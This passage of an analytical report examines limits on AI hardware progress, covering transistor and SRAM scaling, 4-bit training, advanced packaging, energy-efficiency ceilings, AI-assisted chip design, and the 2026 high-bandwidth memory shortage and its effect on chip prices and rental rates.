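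Logic kept shrinking partly because designers simplified it, for example by building each FinFET from fewer fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so designers could not shrink them this way. Very small transistors also differ from one another at random, and a cell whose six transistors are badly matched can lose its bit when read.

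TSMC fit 10% more memory into each square millimetre on N2 without shrinking the memory cell. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the new transistors let TSMC attach twice as many cells to each bit line, the wire that reads a column of cells. The memory then needs fewer of the circuits at the ends of those lines.

WikiChip Fuse calculated the area of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On N16, the chip covers 255 mm², 18% of it SRAM. The chip shrinks to 56 mm² on N5 and 44 mm² on N3, but the SRAM takes up 12.6 mm² on both, so its share of the chip rises to nearly 30% on N3.

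Moore's law began as a forecast about cost, and in that sense it has nearly stopped. A 5 nm wafer costs about 2.1 times as much as a 12 nm one but holds about four times as many transistors, so each transistor costs roughly half as much. But a 3 nm wafer costs another 24% more, and shrinking the example chip from 56 to 44 mm² fits only 27% more copies on each wafer, so the cost per chip falls by only 2%. The cost would fall further for a chip with little SRAM. IT之家 also reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027. A14 will fit about 20% more onto a chip than N2, so if its wafers cost 20% more, the cost per transistor won't fall.

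### Four bits and below

Chip designers have halved the number of bits used to store each number twice, from 16 to 8 and then to 4. They can do so only twice more, which would leave a single bit that can distinguish just two values. It is also not yet clear whether developers can get the full gain from the move from 8 bits to 4 when training models.

In the largest published test of 4-bit training, Agrusa, Chang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and got nearly the same results as with 8 bits. They needed several techniques, including stochastic rounding. The 4-bit format has no value between 1 and 1.5, so the chip rounds 1.2 down to 1 in 60% of cases and up to 1.5 in the other 40%. The average is still 1.2, so rounding errors don't all push the parameters in the same direction. Another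 technique mixes the numbers in a group before rounding, which spreads an extreme value over its neighbours. They also kept some layers in 16 bits.

Training in 4-bit precision still produces a slightly higher loss than 16-bit training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe. Correcting the rounding errors in the channels with the most extreme values reduced the gap to 0.59%, but it went back up to 0.91% without higher precision in the last four layers.

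These small percentages matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the earlier Chinchilla example, with 10^24 FLOP and a loss of 1.911, making up for a 0.94% higher loss would take about 1.7 times as much compute, and making up for 0.59% would take about 1.4 times. If 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit, the net gain would be between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold. That assumes the same percentage gap in a much larger model, which nobody has shown. The models in the outlier study had at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest in *TetraJet-v2* (2025), which proposes a rival method, had about 370 million outside its token tables. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on medium-sized models and leaves larger production runs to future work.

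Formats shorter than 4 bits would probably bring little further improvement, because the overheads don't shrink with the numbers. With NVFP4's scale factors, 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits each, compared with 4.5 for 4-bit ones, so memory traffic would fall by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2. The circuits that add up the products would still need many more bits. Each 2-bit number could also take only four values. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) treats 4 bits as a natural floor, partly because it agrees with estimates of how precisely the brain operates, though that is weak evidence about artificial networks.

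### More silicon in each package

Packaging has more room to grow. TSMC (2026) measures its packages in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. It now makes CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles and plans packages of 14 reticles for 2028, each with about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. For 2029 it plans a system of 40 reticles, about half the area of a 300 mm wafer.

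A package with ten dies could be five times as fast as Rubin without any improvement in transistors. But the buyer would have to pay for the extra silicon and its electricity, as with Blackwell's second die. At 700 watts each, ten dies would draw 7 kilowatts. Part of the gain would come from greater efficiency rather than more silicon, because data travels a shorter distance. TSMC says that optical links built into the package use half the power of modules plugged into the circuit board and have a tenth of the delay.

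TSMC can also bond one die on top of another. On A14, the connections between stacked dies can be 4.5 micrometres apart, according to IT之家, which allows about 49,000 of them per square millimetre. By comparison, an entire stack of Blackwell's memory has 1,024 data connections. Stacking also helps with the SRAM problem, because a designer can put much of the cache on a separate die made on an older, cheaper node, where the cells are just as small.

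Heat is the main obstacle to stacking chips. Two stacked dies like the H100's, both running at full speed, would send up to 1,400 watts through the same surface. Slides from a 2026 Stanford lecture list cooling, the density of connections, and reliability and yield as the challenges for dense stacking. Very large packages can also bend and crack because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. Memory produces less heat than arithmetic, so stacking cache under processors is more likely to work than stacking processors on each other.

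### When would GPUs stop improving?

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate when GPU progress would end. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that process node size and the number of cores explained almost all of the growth in speed. They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. The limit for the node was mostly between 0.7 and 3 nm, and the lower end of that range is roughly the size of a silicon atom. Once the node reaches its limit, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. GPUs used for machine learning have had at least 2.4 million transistors per core, and the lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000.

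In the median of 1,000 simulations, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. The model predicts that performance will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second on ordinary cores.

Rubin has already reached the bottom of that range, at 1.3 × 10^14, but it has two dies, each only about as fast on this measure as the H100 was four years earlier. This apparent early plateau has little to do with atomic limits, since Nvidia has been using its new transistors for matrix units, which the model leaves out. The model also ignores stacked dies.

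The node limit is also doubtful because node names no longer describe a physical length. On a 3 nm process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nm apart, and the industry's 2022 roadmap forecast that this distance would shrink only to 38 nm by 2037. If the numbers in node names keep falling at the current rate, a "0.7 nm" process could arrive in the 2030s without any part of the transistor being that small. The roadmap's forecast that physical dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028 is a better reason for pessimism about density.

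### A limit set by energy

Ho and colleagues asked how many operations a conventional chip could ever do per joule. Energy is a better basis for a limit than size, because a designer can get around a shortage of space by stacking dies but still has to power and cool them. They added up the energy that one 4-bit operation spends on switching transistors and on charging wires:

energy = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²

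They assumed that a chip charges one wire for each transistor it switches. The last column of the table gives the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 | 1.7 × 10^-19 |
| Switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 | 6.3 × 10^-11 |
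| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

The energy range for one switch starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor needs at least ten times as much, or random thermal motion would flip it too often. The number of switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier, which takes about 300 transistors. Typically a tenth of them switch at once, which gives the minimum of 30. The maximum is 3,000, if control circuits and other overheads need ten times as many transistors and nearly all of them switch. Ho and colleagues found that wire capacitance per metre hadn't improved in over a decade, so even the tenfold improvement at the optimistic end of their range would depart from that trend.

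With every quantity at its middle value, the transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires 5.5 × 10^-17, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. The typical error is a factor of five in either direction.

They put this at 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, and they assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one. If the newer Rubin chip draws about 2,000 watts, it does 2 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits, only 1.4 times the H100's figure, and 1.75 × 10^13 at 4 bits. That leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of about 150 at 16 bits and 270 at 4 bits. The two factors differ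 because shorter formats save less energy on a real chip than the square rule predicts.

A factor of 150 to 270 is seven or eight doublings. Processor efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, a pace that would use up the remaining gains in roughly 20 years. TSMC's roadmap is slower, with one doubling about every four years. TSMC says A12 will be up to 2.3 times as efficient in 2029 as N3P, which entered production in 2024. Design improvements would add to that gain.

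The limit also caps how cheap computation can get. Electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the price of the chip, so falling hardware prices can still make computation much cheaper. But even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity would buy at most about 1.7 × 10^23 4-bit operations at the energy limit. Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover analogue or optical computing, or reversible circuits, which recover the energy of each switch instead of turning it into heat. None of these has come close to replacing conventional chips for training.

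### The rising cost of each doubling

Over the next decade, physical limits may matter less than the amount of research needed to approach them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

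Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a decline in productivity. After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as before, so the next doubling adds far more density than the first did, and it would be odd if it took the same effort. This is a fair point about how economists define productivity, but doublings are the useful unit for AI because each equal step in performance has required multiplying compute by the same factor.

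From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort corresponded to about five doublings of density. If effort now stopped growing and that relationship held, progress would slow to half its current pace after five more doublings of density. To keep the old pace, the industry would have to increase its research effort by about 7% a year indefinitely.

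### Can AI do the research?

Chip design suits AI because software can check much of the work before anyone makes a chip. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method, later named AlphaChip, for arranging the large blocks of circuitry on a die. The program places one block at a time, and reinforcement learning trains it to favor layouts with short wires and little congestion. The researchers reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google has used the method on several generations of TPU.

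Other chip designers disputed the result. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, which included Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique, often did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. The reply is serious because prior training is central to the method, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's confidential TPU designs. Google itself reported a modest gain, saying that AlphaChip shortened the wires in its sixth-generation TPU by about 6% compared with human layouts.

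AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip after engineers had checked it. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the standard design software would have caught the same bits later. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of software for training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. Google could use that improvement without waiting for a new chip.

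In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a prototype design for an inference chip, according to 吕's article on the model. The design was for a 45 nm process, which the industry introduced almost 20 years ago, and a prototype is far from a competitive product. Still, designing a whole chip involves many more decisions than removing a few bits from one circuit.

None of this work improves the transistors themselves. To improve those, process engineers have to run experiments on real wafers. TSMC announced A14 three years before its planned production date, and faster analysis by AI would shorten only part of that time.

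The returns that Bloom and colleagues measured nevertheless make a strong feedback loop possible in theory. Suppose AI systems do the research, and doubling chip efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them. Each doubling of efficiency would then double research effort, which would lead to several more doublings of efficiency. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff uses a return of about five for hardware research, close to the figure above. A later analysis by Forethought separates the feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects the software loop to be the fastest because new code doesn't require a factory.

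The return of five doublings for each doubling of research can't last. For energy efficiency, the historical return is closer to four. At that rate, about four times as much research effort would be enough to reach the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated. The last few doublings are much more likely to be far harder than the earlier ones.

Faster chip research would also have a limited effect on overall AI progress. Doubling the pace of improvement in chip speed, from 1.41-fold to about 2-fold a year, would raise the growth of effective compute from 14.7-fold to about 21-fold a year if nothing else changed. On a logarithmic scale, that is 13% faster. Developers would get this gain only after factories had made the new chips in large numbers.

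## Whether factories can make enough chips

In 2026 developers wanted more accelerators than factories could make, and memory was in shorter supply than processors. An accelerator needs logic dies (which do the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and a chipmaker can't make up for a lack of one with more of another:

finished chips = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount needed per chip)

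Suppose factories can supply logic dies for 3 million GPUs, packaging for 2.5 million and memory for 2 million. Memory then limits Nvidia to 2 million GPUs, and doubling the supply of logic dies would not raise that number. If Nvidia put a third less memory on each GPU, there would be enough memory for 3 million, and packaging would limit production to 2.5 million.

### How the bottleneck moved

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each input goes to the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, they used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. As capacity grew, the four designers' share fell to 80–85%, and memory became the limit on chip production. In the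 second half of 2025, they used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even though US export controls had by then removed Chinese buyers from the market.

AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while most went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. An AI chip designer that needs more logic wafers can outbid a phone maker for them, but increasing the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) requires a new production line.

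Nvidia's move to a 3 nm process makes logic scarcer too. The 11% is a share of all wafers from 3 nm to 5 nm. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips come from the 5 nm family, but Rubin uses the 3 nm lines, which Google's and AMD's recent accelerators already share with phone chips. TSMC can't switch a 5 nm line to 3 nm without refitting it. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) reported that capacity was still tight in both TSMC's advanced nodes and its packaging. The memory shortage may free some logic capacity, since phones need memory as well. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) cites a forecast that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7% this year.

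The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI divides the cost as follows:

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

If every cost estimate were wrong in the direction that shifts the result most, memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Epoch AI attributes the rise in that share to chips that carry more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

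### The memory shortage

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. They build it from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers, and they make most of that too. The market researcher TrendForce estimates that a gigabit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026), a report on its November presentation in Seoul. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (DRAMeXchange, 2026) gives another TrendForce estimate, in which HBM takes 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supplies only 9% of the bits. That works out at 2.9 times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, each wafer moved to HBM removes almost three times as much ordinary memory as it adds in HBM.

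Ordinary memory became expensive first. The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, was $8.70 in October 2025. By September 2026 it was $48, according to Herbst, who cites an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company. That is $3 per gigabit, while TrendForce puts the average price of HBM in 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit.

HBM was cheaper because buyers and suppliers fix its price a year at a time. Nvidia opened talks on 2026 prices in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Since early 2026, suppliers have earned more from a wafer of DDR5 server memory than from a wafer of HBM, so they can demand much higher HBM prices for 2027 or make more ordinary memory instead.

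TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 122% in 2027, to $3.70 per gigabit. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) gives the same forecast as 121%, and the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 includes it in a report on a Goldman Sachs webinar. These reports share one origin, so they don't confirm one another. Goldman itself expects increases of 100% to 160% for the main suppliers. TrendForce (2026) reported in August that the bank UBS expected a 79% rise.

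Suppliers expect a long shortage of memory chips. SK Hynix warned in October that it could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive had said in July that 2027 would be the worst year. Team Group's chief executive doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the research centre CSIS, is more cautious, citing industry forecasts of a shortage through at least 2027.

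Customers' behaviour supports the forecasts of a shortage. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and Epoch AI cites reports that major customers have offered to pay for the company's new production lines and even for the EUV machines. Memory companies do have an interest in forecasting a shortage, because customers who fear one sign long contracts at high prices.

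### Why new factories take years

A new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an article from the Canadian research institute CIGI. The company first has to build a clean room, a hall where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the wafers, and then install hundreds of machines, many of which come from only a few suppliers. Engineers run trial wafers until the yield is high enough to sell the product. Even in a working factory, production takes months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes an accelerator's logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before.

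TSMC could expand packaging almost fivefold in two years, probably because the wiring in an interposer is much coarser than a transistor and needs less demanding equipment. Memory makers don't have this advantage. TrendForce expects SK Hynix and Samsung each to add capacity for 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, but doesn't expect a substantial increase in DRAM supply before 2028, because clean-room space is scarce and equipment takes a long time to arrive. The Harvard professor Willy Shih also expects new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028, according to Herbst.

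SK Hynix began building an HBM plant in Indiana in August 2026, and its chief executive expects the plant to make the state a key production base by 2030 (东方财富网, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). 2030 is too late to help with the worst of the shortage.

Lack of money doesn't explain the delay. SK Hynix earned 83.3 trillion won in operating profit in the third quarter alone, more than twice the minimum of 40 trillion won ($30 billion) it plans to spend on capacity in 2026. Memory companies are also cautious because they remember earlier gluts. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. A factory that opens in 2028 has to earn back its cost through the 2030s, and nobody can predict memory prices that far ahead.

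### What dearer memory does to the cost of an operation

If memory is 63% of component cost and its price doubles, component cost rises by 63%. The effect on the buyer depends on how much of the chip's price consists of components.

Components account for a small part of a GB300's selling price. At $1.67 per gigabit, its 288 gigabytes of memory cost about $3,850. If memory is 63% of the total component cost, the components cost about $6,100. Epoch AI's figures for performance and price-performance imply that the chip sells for roughly $43,000, about seven times as much. The table shows the possible effects of a doubling in memory prices.

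| What the seller does | Price of the chip | Price minus components | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | $43,000 | $36,900 | |
| Absorbs the whole cost | $43,000 | $33,000 | Unchanged |
| Passes on the extra dollars | $46,900 | $36,900 | 8% lower |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | $70,100 | $60,100 | 39% lower |

At TrendForce's forecast of $3.70 per gigabit, the memory in each chip would cost $4,700 more than in 2026, an increase equal to 11% of the chip's price. Nvidia could absorb a doubling of memory costs and still keep most of its margin over component costs, although that margin also has to pay for research and other expenses. If Nvidia raised the chip's price by only the added cost, buyers would lose three or four months of the usual improvement in price-performance.

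Bloomberg reported in August that Nvidia planned to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. The higher cost of the HBM in the accelerators would not explain the whole increase, but the servers also contain a lot of ordinary memory, whose price has risen faster, so the increase doesn't prove that Nvidia is using the shortage to widen its margin.

Google has less protection from higher memory prices because it buys its TPUs at close to cost. Doubling the price of memory could lower a TPU's performance per dollar by up to 39%, which would cancel more than a year of improvement. The TPU's apparent cost advantage over Nvidia's chips would shrink, even if Google's design were just as good.

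TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) gives a much larger estimate. It forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that the share going to memory and flash storage will rise from 47% to 68%. If so, spending on everything else would fall by 9% in 2027. The 68% is probably too high, because such a fall is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own forecast of 50–60% more HBM, which is useful only if companies also buy processors and buildings to go with it.

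Higher production costs explain little of the price rise. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue. The shortage raises the price of each computing operation without making manufacturing technology worse, so prices could fall quickly once supply catches up.

### Did renting a chip become more expensive?

Rental prices for AI chips rose in 2026, but estimates of the increase vary. Epoch AI reported a rise of about 30% by May. In September the H100, then four years old, rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Older chips normally get cheaper as new ones arrive, but companies that couldn't get Blackwell or Rubin chips were renting H100s instead.

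The cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly prices in October by 17% for the H100, to $4.50, and by 21% for the B300, to $9.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the H100 that month and an average of $2.74 in actual transactions. The differences among these H100 prices are larger than most of the reported increases. So the reports of unsold servers and falling rents could be accurate for some providers while others were raising prices.

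Demand for the newest chips looked strong at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave rental prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. Ornn's B200 price in September was $6.75, though the two sources may measure prices differently.

High rental prices can take away most of the benefit of a better chip. At 8 bits, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, but Nebius charges 2.1 times as much to rent it. A customer who trains in 8 bits therefore gets about 8% more arithmetic per dollar from the B300. The B300 is a much better deal for work that uses 4-bit arithmetic or needs a lot of memory.

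### A lasting shortage or a glut

One forecast is that memory will hold back AI computing for years. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) projects that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow 50–60% in 2027, more slowly than demand. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens from AI models was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It expected the best models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

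The memory shortage should affect training less than agents. Rubin has about as much memory as Blackwell, the chip before it, but is 3.5 times as fast at 4 bits. Suppose HBM supply grows 55% in a year and is split evenly between Rubin and Blackwell chips. The total peak speed of new chips would then grow about 3.5-fold (1.55 × 2.25), provided TSMC could make enough logic dies. Their total memory would grow only 1.55-fold, and memory size largely determines how many long conversations a server can hold.

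Nvidia has considered using less memory per chip. Its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, was to have HBM stacks of 12 layers, but since the third quarter Nvidia has also been evaluating stacks of eight. The same number of memory dies would supply 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory. 박 reports that eight-layer stacks would cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because the cost of the base die under each stack would be spread over fewer layers. The smaller stacks would help with training more than with agents, since they would allow more GPUs without adding to the total memory.

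The opposing forecast is that high prices will attract too much capacity. Shih has warned that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis (Howell, 2026), also raises the risk of overcapacity. CIGI describes reports of hoarding by traders and major manufacturers, so some of the current demand may not last. A company that orders twice what it needs makes the shortage look worse, and it can stop buying as soon as it expects prices to fall. Investors are already worried. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite the company's record profits.

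Both forecasts could be right at different times, because most of the new capacity won't arrive until 2028. TrendForce itself expects ordinary DRAM price increases to slow to 0–5% a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Indicator | Recent figure | Sign of a lasting shortage | Sign of a glut |
|---|---|---|---|
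| Price for immediate delivery, compared with contracts | 30–50% higher (Team Group) | Stays higher | Falls below contract prices |
| Unsold memory | 31 weeks in early 2023 | A few weeks | Several months |
| SK Hynix's capacity under long-term agreements | Over half for 2027–28 | Customers sign for later years | Customers ask to take less |
| H100 rent per hour | $2.74 to $4.50 | Holds up as Rubin chips arrive | Falls sharply |
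| Cloud companies' capital spending | 50% growth forecast for 2027 | Rises with AI revenue | Companies cut their plans |

The price for immediate delivery will probably change first, because long-term agreements delay changes in other prices. A fall in that price alone wouldn't show whether factories had caught up or AI companies had cut their orders. If prices fell while AI revenue and the number of chips in use kept rising, new capacity would be the more likely cause. Such a fall would also provide the missing test of whether cheaper computation makes developers spend more.
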